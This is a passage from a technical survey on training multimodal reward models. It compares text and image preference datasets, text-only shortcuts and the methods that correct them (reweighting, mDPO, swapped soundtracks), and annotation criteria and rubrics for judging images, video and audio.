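A developer deciding whether to collect text pairs or image pairs for the same job needs a direct comparison, which these experiments don't provide. Zhang and colleagues made one by training a separate reward model on each of eleven datasets, starting each time from Qwen2.5-VL-7B. The table shows six of the datasets. The multimodal average combines three benchmarks, and the text average combines two.

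| Training data | Answers about | Pairs | Multimodal average (%) | Hallucination (%) | Safety and bias (%) | Text average (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| UltraFeedback, widest score gaps | Text | 63,000 | 71.5 | 62.6 | 60.2 | 76.9 |
| Olmo-2 | Text | 378,000 | 69.8 | 57.6 | 85.4 | 75.2 |
| Tulu-3 | Text | 65,000 | 67.8 | 60.4 | 94.7 | 71.2 |
| R1-Reward | Images | 200,000 | 74.0 | 78.4 | 38.2 | 71.2 |
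| RLAIF-V | Images | 83,000 | 65.1 | 92.4 | 81.7 | 67.1 |
| MMPR | Images | 2 million | 64.0 | 95.5 | 97.7 | 64.7 |

On the multimodal average, 63,000 text pairs beat 2 million image pairs. Zhang and colleagues attribute the text data's strength partly to its large amount of safety and mathematics content. Quality also matters within each type. SHP, a text dataset with 348,000 pairs, gave only 54.9% on the multimodal average, and an image dataset with 120,000 pairs gave 49.9%.

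Despite their average score, the text datasets had a serious weakness on hallucination, where they reached at most 62.6%, compared with 78.4% to 95.5% for the image datasets in the table. As with the photos of the rope, the correct label depends on the picture. The highest scores should be treated with some caution, since a model can also do well on such tests by recognizing patterns in the wording.

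Yet text-trained models did as well as the others on the visual question answering part of one benchmark, with scores of 83% to 86%, even though those questions also require the picture. The starting model could already answer many questions about images, and text pairs may have taught it to prefer the answer it recognized as correct. Text pairs gave it no practice in the different task of checking every detail of a long description.

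Zhang and colleagues also tested whether image data improves the judgement of text by comparing a model trained on four text datasets with one trained on the same four plus three image datasets. Adding the image data did not improve results on text benchmarks. Text-only language models trained on the same text did better than both. Zhang and colleagues therefore suggest using a separate reward model for text and choosing between it and the multimodal one according to the input.

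This result is compatible with the table from Jin and colleagues, in which image-question pairs raised accuracy on text to 85.8%, because the two experiments test different things. Image-question pairs have text answers, so they can replace text pairs when a developer has none, but they add little once the developer has text pairs. In the experiment by Jin and colleagues, going from text pairs alone to the full mixture raised accuracy on text by only half a point.

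### Safety preferences

Safety preferences learned from text could plausibly carry over to images, because a request for dangerous help can have much the same meaning whether a user types it or puts it in a picture. Many multimodal models also use an encoder to turn the picture into input for a language model, which writes the answer, so a change in the language model can affect replies to both kinds of request.

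Chakraborty, Shayegani and colleagues (2024), in *Cross-Modal Safety Alignment*, tested whether safety training on text carries over to inputs that include images. They used unlearning to make harmful answers less likely in small open models, along with training that made refusals more likely and kept replies to ordinary questions close to the original ones. They trained only the language model, using only text. Afterward, attacks succeeded much less often, including those that combined images with text. Unlearning with multimodal data took up to six times as much computation and brought no additional benefit.

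The finding that multimodal data adds nothing is weaker than it seems, because the multimodal unlearning used a narrow set of examples. In the same experiments, ordinary fine-tuning on multimodal examples had little effect with that set but worked much better with a more varied one. Chakraborty and colleagues were therefore comparing datasets as well as modalities. Unlearning also differs from learning from preference pairs, although both teach a model to favor one reply over another.

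Later results on reward models show that text can help but doesn't always. In Zhang and colleagues' comparison, accuracy on safety and bias ranged from 60.2% to 94.7% for text datasets and from 38.2% to 97.7% for image datasets. R1-Reward was the best image dataset on the multimodal average but by far the worst on safety, so a dataset's content evidently matters more than its modality. With MSRL, safety accuracy rose from 84.3% to 96.4%, but Wang and colleagues did not measure how much of the gain came from the text stage.

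Some safety judgements also depend on the picture. "Can I take two of these?" is a harmless question about a photo of biscuits but a risky one about a photo of strong medicine. A text pair can teach a model to be careful with medicine, but not to recognize it in a photo. In all of these tests the model replied in text, so they don't show whether a safety preference learned from text would stop a model from producing a harmful image or a deceptive voice recording.

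### Where the evidence runs out

The experiments support reusing text preferences for understanding tasks. A developer who wants to judge written answers about images, video or sound can start with text pairs and will need much less multimodal data. For hallucination, however, the developer still needs pairs that someone has checked against the picture. Text pairs alone are a poor basis for judging generated images and videos. Ko and colleagues show that a small amount of written reasoning can help, but it relies on visual abilities that the model already has.

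The gains on audio generation look encouraging but are harder to assess, because all the clips in that part of Omni-RewardBench came from one model, Tango, which produces sounds from descriptions. A preference between two clips of rain is weak evidence of what people prefer in the tone of voice, pacing or pronunciation of a spoken answer. None of the experiments tested answers that mix text and images, or the choice between a written answer and a diagram.

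The largest untested case is the all-modality model itself. Almost all of this work trains judges, and the other model that Wang and colleagues trained using RoVRM produced only text. If a network generates text, images, video and audio with the same weights, training it on text preferences could also change its output in the other modalities. That output might follow instructions more closely, or it might get worse, as the judgement of images did after training on text pairs in the experiment by Jin and colleagues. Testing this would require training such a model on text pairs alone and asking people to compare its images, videos and speech before and after.

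## Why multimodal pairs can still teach only text patterns

Text pairs did worst on hallucination, where the correct label depends on the picture. Collecting pairs that include pictures may not fix this, because a reward model learns whatever predicts the label most easily. Suppose every pair in a dataset comes with a photo of a rope, and the rejected answers nearly always mention another object, such as a bucket. A model can reach high accuracy by penalizing any mention of another object, without checking whether the photo shows a bucket. This is a text-only shortcut, a pattern in the wording of the answers that predicts the label without the image, video or sound.

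### Training and testing without the images

Li, Wen and colleagues (2025), in *The Devil Is in the Details*, measured how far reward models rely on such shortcuts. They used three datasets of questions about images, each with a different source of labels. In VLFeedback, GPT-4V judged four answers to each of about 79,000 instructions. POVID pairs about 16,000 good answers with rejected versions that contain inserted hallucinations. For RLHF-V, people corrected the errors in about 5,000 model-written answers.

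The team trained a separate reward model on each dataset, starting from InternVL2-8B, a model that accepts images. The test pairs came from the same dataset but used different images. The team then repeated the experiment without the images in training, in testing or in both. The table gives accuracy in percent.

| Images in training | Images in testing | VLFeedback | POVID | RLHF-V | Average drop |
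|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Yes | Yes | 87.1 | 100.0 | 87.0 | – |
| No | No | 85.4 | 99.5 | 85.5 | 1.2 |
| No | Yes | 86.2 | 99.8 | 84.0 | 1.4 |
| Yes | No | 82.5 | 98.8 | 84.3 | 2.8 |

Removing the images from both training and testing lowered accuracy by only 1.2 points on average. Models that never received an image chose the right answer to questions about images at least 85% of the time. Models trained with images but tested without them averaged 88.5%, so they too had learned mostly from the text.

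High accuracy without images can be legitimate. An answer that omits a step in tying a bowline is worse than a complete one, whatever the photo shows. But a general preference for complete answers should also hold on other datasets, so Li and colleagues tested each reward model on all three datasets, this time with the images.

| Trained on | Tested on VLFeedback | Tested on POVID | Tested on RLHF-V |
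|---|---|---|---|
| VLFeedback | 87.1 | 89.5 | 69.0 |
| POVID | 60.0 | 100.0 | 47.8 |
| RLHF-V | 67.5 | 75.0 | 87.0 |

Models averaged 91.4% accuracy on the dataset they were trained on and 68.1% on the others. The model trained on POVID was perfect on POVID and slightly worse than guessing on RLHF-V. Dataset size explains little of this drop. A model trained on only 3,000 VLFeedback instructions averaged 78.8% on the other two datasets, against 79.3% for one trained on all 79,000.

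### How much of the drop comes from shortcuts

The datasets might disagree about what makes an answer good, since GPT-4V labelled one and people corrected answers for another. To isolate the effect of shortcuts, Li and colleagues introduced a measure called shortcut-failure degradation. They train two reward models on the same dataset, one with images and one without. They then test both on pairs from a different dataset and split those pairs by whether the text-only model gets them right. The degradation is the difference in the multimodal model's accuracy between the two groups. If it scores 90% where the text-only model succeeds and 50% where it fails, the degradation is 40 points.

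Across the six combinations of training and test data, the degradation ranged from 14.2 to 57.5 points and averaged 39.5. The multimodal models mostly failed where the text-only models did, even though they had the images.

The figure probably overstates the role of shortcuts, because two models with the same starting point and training pairs tend to fail on the same difficult or mislabelled pairs, even if one of them uses the image well. The evidence is stronger when combined with the first experiment, where removing the images made little difference.

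### The shortcut in POVID

POVID creates rejected answers by inserting hallucinations, which often add descriptions that the question didn't ask for. The model learns to treat such descriptions as a sign of a bad answer. Suppose the question is "What color is the rope?" The preferred answer is "The rope is blue," and the rejected one is "The rope is red, and a bucket stands beside it." After thousands of similar pairs, the model may prefer "The rope is red" to "The rope is blue and lies coiled on the dock," because the correct answer now contains the extra detail. When Li and colleagues made slight edits of this kind to a POVID pair, neither the text-only model nor the multimodal one scored the correct answer higher.

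Length is another clue to which answer is preferred. The preferred answer is the longer one in only 31.5% of POVID's training pairs, compared with 59.8% in VLFeedback and 67.8% in RLHF-V. A model that learned from POVID to favor short answers would often choose wrongly on RLHF-V, which may partly explain the score of 47.8%. But always choosing the shorter answer would be right for at most 68.5% of POVID's pairs, while the text-only model scored 99.5%. When the team balanced the test sets so that preferred answers were not longer overall than rejected ones, the text-only models lost only a little accuracy. The models had therefore also learned finer patterns in the wording.

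A larger model doesn't solve the problem. Versions with 2, 4 and 8 billion parameters all did poorly at judging RLHF-V pairs after training on POVID. Dividing each image into more pieces, which gives the model finer visual detail, somewhat improved accuracy on unfamiliar datasets, but going from six pieces to twelve hardly reduced the degradation.

### Giving more weight to pairs that need the image

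Li and colleagues consider it impractical to remove every shortcut from a dataset, since people may not notice many of them. Their repair instead changes how much each pair counts in training. A text-only reward model trains alongside the multimodal one, and each pair receives the weight

weight = L_text / (L_multimodal + L_text)

where L_text and L_multimodal are the Bradley–Terry penalties that the two models incur on that pair. The training program multiplies the multimodal model's penalty by this weight.

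In the bear stories, the penalty is 0.31 for a correct choice and 1.31 for an incorrect one. If the multimodal model is right and the text-only model is wrong, the weight is 1.31 / 1.62, or 0.81. If both are right by the same margin, it is 0.5. If the text-only model is so confidently right that its penalty is only 0.05, the weight drops to 0.14. Pairs that both models get equally wrong also receive 0.5, so a mislabeled pair doesn't automatically get the most weight. After training, the developer discards the text-only model, so the reward model needs no more compute to run than before.

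Reweighting raised average accuracy across datasets from 68.1% to 78.5% and lowered accuracy within datasets from 91.4% to 90.2%. Shortcut-failure degradation fell in all six combinations. Accuracy across datasets also rose for the smaller models, by 6.4 points for the 2-billion-parameter model and 6.8 points for the 4-billion-parameter model.

Reweighting also helped when the reward models chose among 64 answers to each question and GPT-4o graded the choice. On MM-Vet, a test of varied image skills, InternVL2-8B scored 43.4 with no selection. Selection by an ordinary reward model trained on RLHF-V lowered the score to 39.9, while selection by the reweighted version raised it to 44.5. Reweighting improved the result for every combination of the three training sets and three benchmarks, though sometimes by less than a point. But reweighting can only emphasize useful pairs that a dataset already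 has, and a dataset like POVID, where wording predicts almost every label, has few.

### The same problem in DPO

DPO trains the answering model directly, and that model can learn shortcuts in the same way. *mDPO* (Wang, Zhou and colleagues, 2024) trained one copy of Bunny-v1.0-3B, a small model that accepts images, on 10,000 preference pairs about images, and another copy on the same pairs without the images. On MMHalBench, which tests for hallucination, the copy trained without images scored about the same or slightly better. The paper calls this "unconditional preference" because the model learns to prefer one answer regardless of the image.

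An ordinary DPO pair has one image and two answers. Wang and colleagues added image-conditional pairs, which have one answer and two images. The original image is the preferred one, and a randomly cropped version is the rejected one. The loss has the familiar form, but the images differ instead of the answers:

loss = −log σ( β log [π(y|m, q) / π_ref(y|m, q)] − β log [π(y|m′, q) / π_ref(y|m′, q)] )

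Here y is the preferred answer, q the question, m the original image and m′ the cropped one. The answer is the same on both sides, so its wording can't explain the preference. The full method, mDPO, combines this loss with ordinary DPO and a third term that discourages the model from making the preferred answer less likely. DPO alone allows the preferred answer to become less likely, as long as the rejected answer's likelihood falls even more.

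The Bunny model scored 2.11 out of 6 on MMHalBench before preference training, 2.28 after DPO and 2.96 after mDPO. Without the image-conditional pairs, mDPO reached only 2.36. The largest improvement was on questions that wrongly assume something about the picture, where the score rose from 1.50 with DPO to 4.17 with mDPO. Part of the reduction in hallucination may come from more cautious answers. On the AMBER benchmark, answers mentioned 74.1% of a picture's objects with DPO but 67.4% with mDPO.

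### Better rejected images

Cropping can replace the textual shortcut with a visual one. *Symmetrical Visual Contrastive Optimization* (Wu, Sun et al., 2025) points out that a model can learn to reject images that look damaged without comparing them with the answer. Its dataset instead contains about 11,000 pairs of images that differ in a meaningful detail, such as an object's color or the number of objects, and each image has its own correct answer. Each image is preferred for its own answer and rejected for the other, so the model gains nothing by always avoiding edited images. *Re-Align* (2025) takes a simpler approach, replacing the crop with a similar image retrieved from the same dataset.

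*Learning from Fine-Grained Visual Discrepancies* (Deng, Zou and colleagues, 2026) made the contrast more precise by editing the photo. If a rejected answer mentions a bucket that isn't there, an image editor adds one and changes as little else as possible. The answer with the bucket is now correct, and the originally preferred answer becomes the rejected one. The team produced 19,453 such examples, using one AI model to plan and check the edits and another to make them.

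Deng and colleagues also identify a mathematical flaw in the image-conditional loss. In ordinary DPO, the constant Z cancels because both answers follow the same prompt. But the image is part of the prompt, so two images give two values of Z, and their difference remains as an unknown offset. To avoid this, they put both images in one prompt and tell the model which one to answer about. The loss then compares two answers to the same prompt, so Z cancels again.

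The gains from these refinements are modest. Deng and colleagues compared several methods on five benchmarks. Replacing contrasting images generated from scratch with their edited ones raised the existing methods' overall scores by 0.08 to 0.61 points on one model and by 0.25 to 1.23 on another. On the second model, ordinary DPO with the edited data raised the score from 62.46 to 66.08, while the team's full method reached 66.82, so most of the improvement didn't require the new loss. On the first model, the full method lowered accuracy on AMBER's questions about relations between objects from 74.5% to 70.5%, possibly because only 828 of the edited examples concerned relations.

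### Sound that the model guesses from the picture

Video with sound allows a further shortcut, since a model can predict the sound from the picture. Given footage of a silent police car, it may report a siren. In most recordings the prediction would be right, so ordinary preference pairs don't penalize the shortcut.

*OmniDPO* (Chen, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) extended image-conditional training to video and audio by adding random noise to one of the two streams. The model learns to assign the correct answer a higher probability with the clean recording than with the noisy one. The dataset, which has 9,141 pairs from 1,076 videos, also includes ordinary pairs in which the preferred answer takes account of the sound and the rejected answer ignores it. Average scores rose by 3.48% and 4.23% on two hallucination benchmarks, CMM and AVHBench.

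However, a noisy recording of a siren still broadly matches the police car. *Don't Let the Video Speak* (Baid, Xue and Grauman, 2026) therefore replaces the whole soundtrack with one from another clip. Its method, ACPO, uses two kinds of pair. In the first, the prompt asks the model what it hears, the preferred answer describes the new soundtrack, and the rejected answer describes the picture. In the second, a single answer describes the original clip, and the model should give it a lower probability with the new soundtrack than with the original.

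On AVHBench's questions about sounds that the picture wrongly suggests, ACPO raised accuracy from 74.0% to 79.9%. Ordinary DPO reached 76.0%, and Baid and colleagues' own version of OmniDPO reached 78.4%. When they trained on the first kind of pair without swapping the soundtracks, accuracy was lower than with either kind of swap they tried. This supports their explanation, because with the original soundtrack a model can often find the preferred description from the picture alone. ACPO also lowered the share of real sounds that the model correctly confirmed, from 88.5% to 82.8%.

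Ma and Lin (2026), in *Seeing What Should Be Heard*, used swapped soundtracks both to measure the shortcut and to remove it. They take two clips for which the same question has different answers, such as "Is there a cello sound?", and combine their pictures and sounds in all four ways:

| | Sound of a cello | Sound of a trumpet |
|---|---|---|
| Picture of a cello | Yes | No |
| Picture of a trumpet | Yes | No |

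The correct answer follows the sound. For each combination, the researchers record how strongly the model favors "yes" over "no", then calculate how much that changes on average when they swap the sound (E_A) and when they swap the picture (E_V). The shortcut index is the picture's share of the total effect:

index = |E_V| / (|E_A| + |E_V|)

When answering questions about sound, HumanOmniV2, an open model for video and audio, relied about as much on the picture as on the sound. It scored 0.498 on a scale where 0 means a model ignores the picture and 0.5 means it relies equally on both. Reinforcement learning did not correct this, and some rewards meant to encourage the use of each modality increased the picture's influence.

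Ma and Lin then trained a related model on such grids. Each picture appears once with "yes" and once with "no", so the model can't predict the label from the picture alone. On new questions, the index fell 59.9%, from 0.559 to 0.224. When the two modalities conflicted, the model's written answers followed the sound 13.7 percentage points more often. Removing one modality from some training examples instead left the index about twice as high as training on the full grid did, because a missing picture doesn't contradict the sound.

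### Pairs whose label changes with the evidence

These repairs share the principle that a pair teaches a model to use an image or a sound if changing the image or sound would change the label. The two photos of a rope, one straight and one already looped, meet this condition.

A builder can get part of the benefit with less effort by changing one fact in an answer. *Unsupervised Multimodal Reward Modeling* (Li, Fan et al., 2026) took captions from the web and altered single details, such as turning a red fence blue. The two versions have the same author and style and usually the same length, so a model can't use those features to predict the label. Using captions of other images as the rejected answers produced 99% accuracy in training, but the resulting reward model did worse on a benchmark than the untrained one. With 15,000 pairs each, the altered captions beat pairs from RLAIF-V by 3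 to 4 points on one benchmark and 2 to 5 on another. This comparison trained only a small scoring layer, leaving the rest of the model unchanged.

Altered captions don't fully meet the condition, because the original caption is always the preferred one. A model could still learn that some combinations of words are unusual. Some of the edits also shortened the captions slightly. Scores on a length-sensitive safety test ranged from 99.8% for a 2-billion-parameter model to 18.7% for an 8-billion-parameter one. Pairing each altered caption with an image it accurately describes would remove the advantage of the original wording.

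For image generation, the two answers are pictures, so the equivalent shortcut is to choose the more attractive picture and ignore the prompt. A dataset builder can counter this by keeping both pictures and changing the prompt so that the previously rejected picture becomes the correct one.

### A test for dataset builders

A dataset builder can check for text-only shortcuts before collecting thousands more pairs:

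1. Set aside test pairs whose images do not appear in the training data.
2. Train two reward models from the same starting point, one with the images and one with a plain gray rectangle in place of each image. Compare their accuracy on the test pairs, giving each model the kind of image it trained on.
3. For a few hundred test pairs, keep the question and both answers but substitute an image that should reverse the label. Ask an annotator to confirm the new label.
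4. Count how often the model trained with images chooses correctly for both the original and the substitute.

If the two models in step 2 score about the same, predicting the labels rarely requires the image. With 400 test pairs, as in POVID and RLHF-V, chance can move an accuracy of 86% by about three points either way, so a small difference may not be meaningful. In step 4, a model that ignores the image never gets both versions right, while one that guesses at random gets both right 25% of the time. The same procedure works for sound, using silence in step 2 and a different soundtrack in step 3.

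The result of step 2 depends on the task. *Same Reward, Different Skills* (2026) describes a similar control for reinforcement learning. Training with gray images gave much of the improvement that real images gave on a set of geometry problems, but essentially none on a task that required the model to examine the picture. Captions can also weaken the training signal. With a caption of each image added to the prompt, the model still earned nearly the full reward but gained 0.12 on the visual skill, compared with 0.32 without captions.

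A builder should try to bring the text-only model down to 50% only on the pairs for which annotators say they needed the image or sound to decide. In some other pairs, one answer is better because it is clearer or more complete, and a reward model should learn that from the wording.

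## What annotators are asked to judge

The standard an annotator applies determines whether a preference label should depend on the picture or only on the wording. Asked only "Which answer is better?", one annotator may choose the more accurate answer and another the better written one. Many dataset builders therefore break the question into criteria. The criteria they choose affect how useful text-only data can be, because a model can learn from it only the standards that written answers can meet or fail.

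### The criteria in Align Anything

Ji and colleagues define preference as how well an answer follows the instruction, and split it into ten criteria. Three are modality-agnostic, meaning they apply to every kind of output. The other seven are modality-specific and apply only to some tasks.

| Criterion | What the annotator checks | Tasks |
|---|---|---|
| Prompt adherence | The answer contains what the prompt asked for | All eight |
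| Rule conformity | The answer obeys the logical, physical, biological or scientific principles that apply to its subject | All eight |
| Information richness | The answer is detailed and thorough | All eight |
| Clarity | The text is coherent, grammatical and easy to understand | T2T, TI2T, TV2T, TA2T, TI2TI |
| Aesthetics | The image, video or sound is appealing | T2I, T2V, T2A, TI2TI |
| Cross-modal consistency | The text and the image agree in content, style and message | TI2TI |
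| Audio consistency | The sound flows steadily, without abrupt changes | T2A |
| Temporal consistency | Each video frame leads smoothly to the next | T2V |
| Content coherence | The parts of the video fit together and make sense | T2V |
| Motion naturalness | People and objects move realistically | T2V |

An annotator applies four criteria to a written answer or an image, five to a sound, six to an answer that mixes text and images, and seven to a video. For each criterion, the annotator (a person or an AI model) scores both answers from 0 to 3 and explains the scores. The dataset also records an overall preference.

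### A video comparison with a split result

Suppose a user asks for a close-up video of hands tying a bowline. Clip A shows every step and ends with a correct knot, but the light flickers and the hands jerk from one position to the next. Clip B is smooth and beautifully lit, but the hands never pass the end behind the standing part, and the finished knot somehow holds a load that would pull a real one apart. An annotator might score the clips like this:

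| Criterion | Clip A | Clip B |
|---|---|---|
| Prompt adherence | 3 | 2 |
| Rule conformity | 3 | 1 |
| Information richness | 3 | 1 |
| Aesthetics | 1 | 3 |
| Temporal consistency | 1 | 3 |
| Content coherence | 2 | 2 |
| Motion naturalness | 1 | 3 |
| Total | 14 | 15 |

Clip A scores higher on all three shared criteria, while clip B scores higher on three of the four modality-specific criteria and ties on the fourth. Clip B also has the higher total, but only because the scheme has more modality-specific criteria for video than shared ones. If the scores are first averaged within each group so that both groups count equally, clip A scores higher, at 2.13 to 2.04.

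Ji and colleagues don't assign weights to the criteria, so the overall preference depends on how much each one matters to the annotator. Someone learning the knot would choose clip A, while someone who needs background footage for a sailing advertisement would choose clip B.

If the dataset keeps only the label "B", a reward model can't be trained to identify which difference between the clips led to that choice. Training raises the score of whatever distinguishes clip B, including the missing step. A reward model trained on text would probably prefer clip A if it received an accurate description of the steps in each clip. That choice would be correct about the knot but would count as an error because it disagrees with the label.

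### What training on an overall score can cost

Xu, Huang and colleagues (2026), in *VisionReward*, made the weights explicit. For each video, their model answers 64 yes-or-no questions, grouped into nine dimensions. "Is the movement smooth?", for example, belongs to stability. The video's score is a weighted sum of the answers:

R = w₁x₁ + w₂x₂ + … + w₆₄x₆₄

Here x is 1 for "yes" and 0 for "no", and w is the weight of the question. Xu and colleagues estimated the weights by fitting the Bradley–Terry formula to human preferences on 1,795 pairs of videos, so a developer can see how much each question counts. On pairs of six-second videos with a clear winner, the weighted score picked the same video as people 72.1% of the time, compared with 54.9% for VideoScore, an earlier reward model for video.

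Xu and colleagues then used the scores to choose about 5,000 pairs for training the video generator CogVideoX-5B with DPO. In one version, the preferred video only needed a higher total score. In the other, it also had to score at least as high as the rejected video on every dimension. The table shows the generator's average scores.

| Training pairs | Match with the prompt | Amount of movement | Objects keep their shape | Total |
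|---|---|---|---|---|
| None (original model) | 1.733 | 0.053 | 0.653 | 4.303 |
| Higher total | 1.697 | 0.034 | 0.741 | 4.515 |
| At least as good on every dimension | 1.766 | 0.042 | 0.721 | 4.573 |

Choosing pairs by total score raised the generator's total but made it worse at following prompts and reduced the movement in its videos. Movement may have fallen because an object keeps its shape more easily if it hardly moves. In about 28% of these pairs, the preferred video was worse on at least one dimension. The stricter rule removed such pairs, which corrected the decline in following prompts but only part of the loss of movement.

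VisionReward both chose the pairs and scored the results, so viewers might not notice the changes it measured. The stricter rule also discards every pair that involves a trade-off. It would drop the two bowline clips, so the generator would not learn from them whether a missing step is worse than a flicker.

### Do the shared criteria mean the same thing everywhere?

Rule conformity is the least convincing of the three modality-agnostic criteria because Ji and colleagues' definition includes "modality-specific constraints". In an essay about knots, breaking a rule means making a false claim, such as that a bowline holds without the final tuck. In a video, it can mean that the rope passes through a solid hand. Text pairs can teach a reward model that the claim is false, but they contain no video from which it could learn to recognize the impossible motion.

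The criterion also overlaps with motion naturalness, which covers whether movement obeys physical laws. An annotator could therefore penalize clip A's jerking hands under both criteria.

Information richness overlaps with aesthetics in the same way, since the definition of aesthetics for images and video includes richness of detail. How much information people want also depends on the medium. In the study by Cho and colleagues, listeners rated the length of answers lower than readers did, so a preference for thoroughness learned from text could make spoken answers worse.

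Aesthetics is a modality-specific criterion, but it still covers quite different judgements. For images, it includes lighting, color harmony, creativity and emotional effect. For audio, it mostly means clear, smooth sound without noise or distortion, which is closer to a technical check than a matter of taste. A reward model can't learn to penalize hiss in audio from aesthetics scores for photographs.

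Ji and colleagues apply content coherence only to video, but a written story can also have parts that don't fit together. Text preferences might therefore help more with this criterion than its video-only label suggests.

A larger gap is that no criterion for understanding tasks specifically covers whether an answer describes a photo accurately. Annotators judge such an answer by the same four criteria as an answer to an ordinary written question. They could penalize mention of a bucket that isn't in the photo under prompt adherence, which includes relevance to the picture, or under rule conformity. But reward models trained on text did worst on hallucination, so it deserves its own criterion.

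*Multi-Crit* (Xiong, Ge and colleagues, 2025), a benchmark of written answers about images, separates accuracy from visual grounding, which is how well an answer refers to visible details. The two can conflict, because an answer that mentions more details has more chances to get one wrong.

Prompt adherence is the strongest candidate for a criterion that applies to every modality, since people want what they asked for in any medium. But a reward model that learned this criterion from text may be unable to apply it to other media. To check whether a picture shows an otter in an orange scarf, for example, the model has to recognize the scarf and its color, which text pairs don't train it to do.

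### Writing a standard for each comparison

In Jin and colleagues' Omni-RewardBench, annotators look at the prompt and both answers, then write one or more free-form criteria for comparing them instead of using a fixed list. For each criterion, they record which answer is better or that the two are equal. With the bowline clips, clip A is better under "The finished knot should be able to hold a load", and clip B is better under "The hands should move smoothly". Both labels are correct, and nobody has to decide which criterion matters more.

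The criteria can be very specific. One is whether a 3D sword looks as if it could work as a real weapon, and another is whether an owl-like character's face is symmetrical. Annotators wrote an average of 7.6 criteria per pair of images and 4.4 per pair of videos, but fewer than three per pair of written answers. The benchmark's 509 image comparisons may therefore come from fewer than 100 different pairs of images.

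This freedom makes quality harder to control. Jin and colleagues discarded 23% of their samples because the criteria were too vague or too specific, and another 15% because annotators disagreed about the preferred answer.

Judges also have trouble keeping to the criterion. In one example, the task was to replace a cup of coffee in a photo with beer, and the criterion was whether the beer was easy to recognize. The annotators preferred an image with several glasses of beer. GPT-4o, which was told to ignore everything except the criterion, accepted that the beer was recognizable in both images but chose the other one because it had a single glass and left the surroundings intact.

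Jin and colleagues tested how common this problem is. They first asked each model to choose between two answers without a criterion, to find its default preference. They then gave the model the criterion and compared its accuracy where the default matched the annotators' label under that criterion with its accuracy where the two conflicted. Accuracy was lower where they conflicted, by 26.3 percentage points for GPT-4o-mini and 18.5 for Claude 3.5 Sonnet, both older models.

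These figures don't mean that the models mostly ignored the criteria. A model that always kept its default choice would be right on every comparison in the group without conflicts and wrong on every comparison in the group with conflicts, a difference of 100 points. The measured drops may also overstate the influence of the defaults. A model is more likely to choose wrongly on a difficult comparison, with or without a criterion, so the group with conflicts contains a larger share of difficult comparisons.

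In a newer study by Xiong and colleagues, annotators compared pairs of answers on up to five criteria, one at a time. The preferred answer depended on the criterion for 69% of the open-ended prompts and 87% of the reasoning prompts. Such conflicts are probably less common in ordinary use, because the team deliberately kept pairs that had them.

The best of the 25 judges, OpenAI's o4-mini, was right on every criterion for 32.8% of open-ended prompts and 53.2% of reasoning prompts. GPT-5 reached 29.8% and 45.2%. Guessing would give a little over 10%, since each prompt had slightly more than three criteria on average. Newer models may do better, but a judge can be fairly accurate on single criteria and still get most whole comparisons wrong, as o4-mini did on open-ended prompts, where it was right on about 70% of the individual judgements.

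Training on overall labels doesn't reliably teach a judge to separate criteria. Xiong and colleagues counted a judge as recognizing a trade-off if it favored different answers under at least one pair of conflicting criteria. On open-ended prompts, Qwen2.5-VL-7B did so in 36.1% of cases, while UnifiedReward, a judge trained from that model, did so in 16.5%. R1-Reward, trained from the same model, improved to 45.6% on open-ended prompts but scored 62.4% on reasoning prompts, below the original model's 66.1%. Both trained judges became better at judging visual grounding, so the overall labels did teach them something about images.

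Training on written criteria appears to help more. Jin and colleagues' reward model averaged 65.9% accuracy when trained without the pairs that have free-form criteria, almost eight points lower than with them. The criterion for each of these pairs could favor either answer, and the label followed the criterion, so a reward model can't rely on the answers alone. But the benchmark tests the same ability to apply a given criterion, and the extra pairs made the training set larger.

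A developer who uses such a reward model for RLHF still has to choose the criteria for each prompt and, if there is more than one criterion, decide how much weight to give each.

### One rubric for every modality

*Omni-RRM* (Kong, Ma and colleagues, 2026) uses the same five criteria for every comparison: fluency, relevance, accuracy, reasoning and safety. Annotators may add notes, for example on the timing of events in a video. Two AI models applied this rubric to produce about 41,000 training pairs, of which 17,000 concern images, 12,200 video and 11,800 audio.

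All the answers in these pairs are text. The rubric covers questions about images, video and audio, but not generated images, videos or sounds. Fluency makes little sense as a standard for a photograph, and none of the five criteria covers color or natural movement. The rubric would need substantial changes before anyone could use it to judge the bowline clips.

Safety is a useful addition, since none of Ji and colleagues' ten criteria covers it directly. However, the AI annotators only explain their judgement on each criterion, then give the answer one overall score from 0 to 10. The scoring guide bases this score largely on how many criteria an answer does badly on. Problems with two or three criteria mean 3 to 5 points, and problems with four or five mean 0 to 2. The guide doesn't make clear how to score an answer that is fluent, relevant, accurate and well reasoned, but dangerous.

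Kong and colleagues first trained Omni-RRM to imitate the written judgements, then used reinforcement learning. Half of the reward depends on the verdict and scores, 30% on the explanation and 20% on the format. The model earns most of the explanation reward just by writing some text under each of the five headings. The rest depends on whether comparison words such as "better" and "than" support the verdict. It can therefore earn the full explanation reward even if its reasons are false.

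The explanations it was trained on were also imperfect. Four people reviewed 300 training pairs and accepted 79% of the explanations as coherent, based on the input and consistent with the verdict.

Kong and colleagues measured the effect of the rubric by training another model with the same two-stage process but without written explanations. The table gives accuracy in percent for the 7-billion-parameter models.

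| Benchmark | Answers about | Starting model | Trained without the rubric | Trained with the rubric |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| VL-RewardBench, reasoning | Images | 57.8 | 64.0 | 67.1 |
| Multimodal RewardBench, preference | Images | 57.5 | 60.6 | 72.9 |
| ShareGPT-Video | Video | 66.3 | 68.7 | 80.2 |
| Audio-HH-RLHF | Spoken prompts | 62.4 | 64.3 | 66.8 |
| Average | | 61.0 | 64.4 | 71.8 |

The rubric added 7.4 points on average. But the model trained without it produced no written reasoning, so the gain could come from writing out reasons rather than from these five criteria. A better comparison would be a model trained to write out its reasons without set criteria.

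The audio result is also weak evidence about preferences specific to sound. Kong and colleagues made that benchmark by converting the prompts of HH-RLHF, a text dataset, into synthetic speech and keeping the original labels. The benchmark tests whether a judge can apply text preferences after hearing the question.

Their experiments with different training data show more about which standards carry over. Training a 3-billion-parameter model only on answers about audio raised its accuracy on answers about video from 58.1% to 65.8%, close to the 67.4% it reached with all the data. But its accuracy on answers about images fell from 53.7% to 52.4%, while training on all the data raised it to 58.5%. The 7-billion-parameter model also improved on ordinary text, from 67.6% to 69.8%, although its training data included no text-only questions.

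Standards for written answers can therefore carry over from one subject to another, though they don't always. This agrees with Jin and colleagues' finding that the kind of answer in a pair matters more than the kind of input.

The gains were smaller in practical use. Using Omni-RRM to choose among five answers to each question raised accuracy by 0.6 to 1.7 points over picking the most common answer.

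### Choosing a scheme

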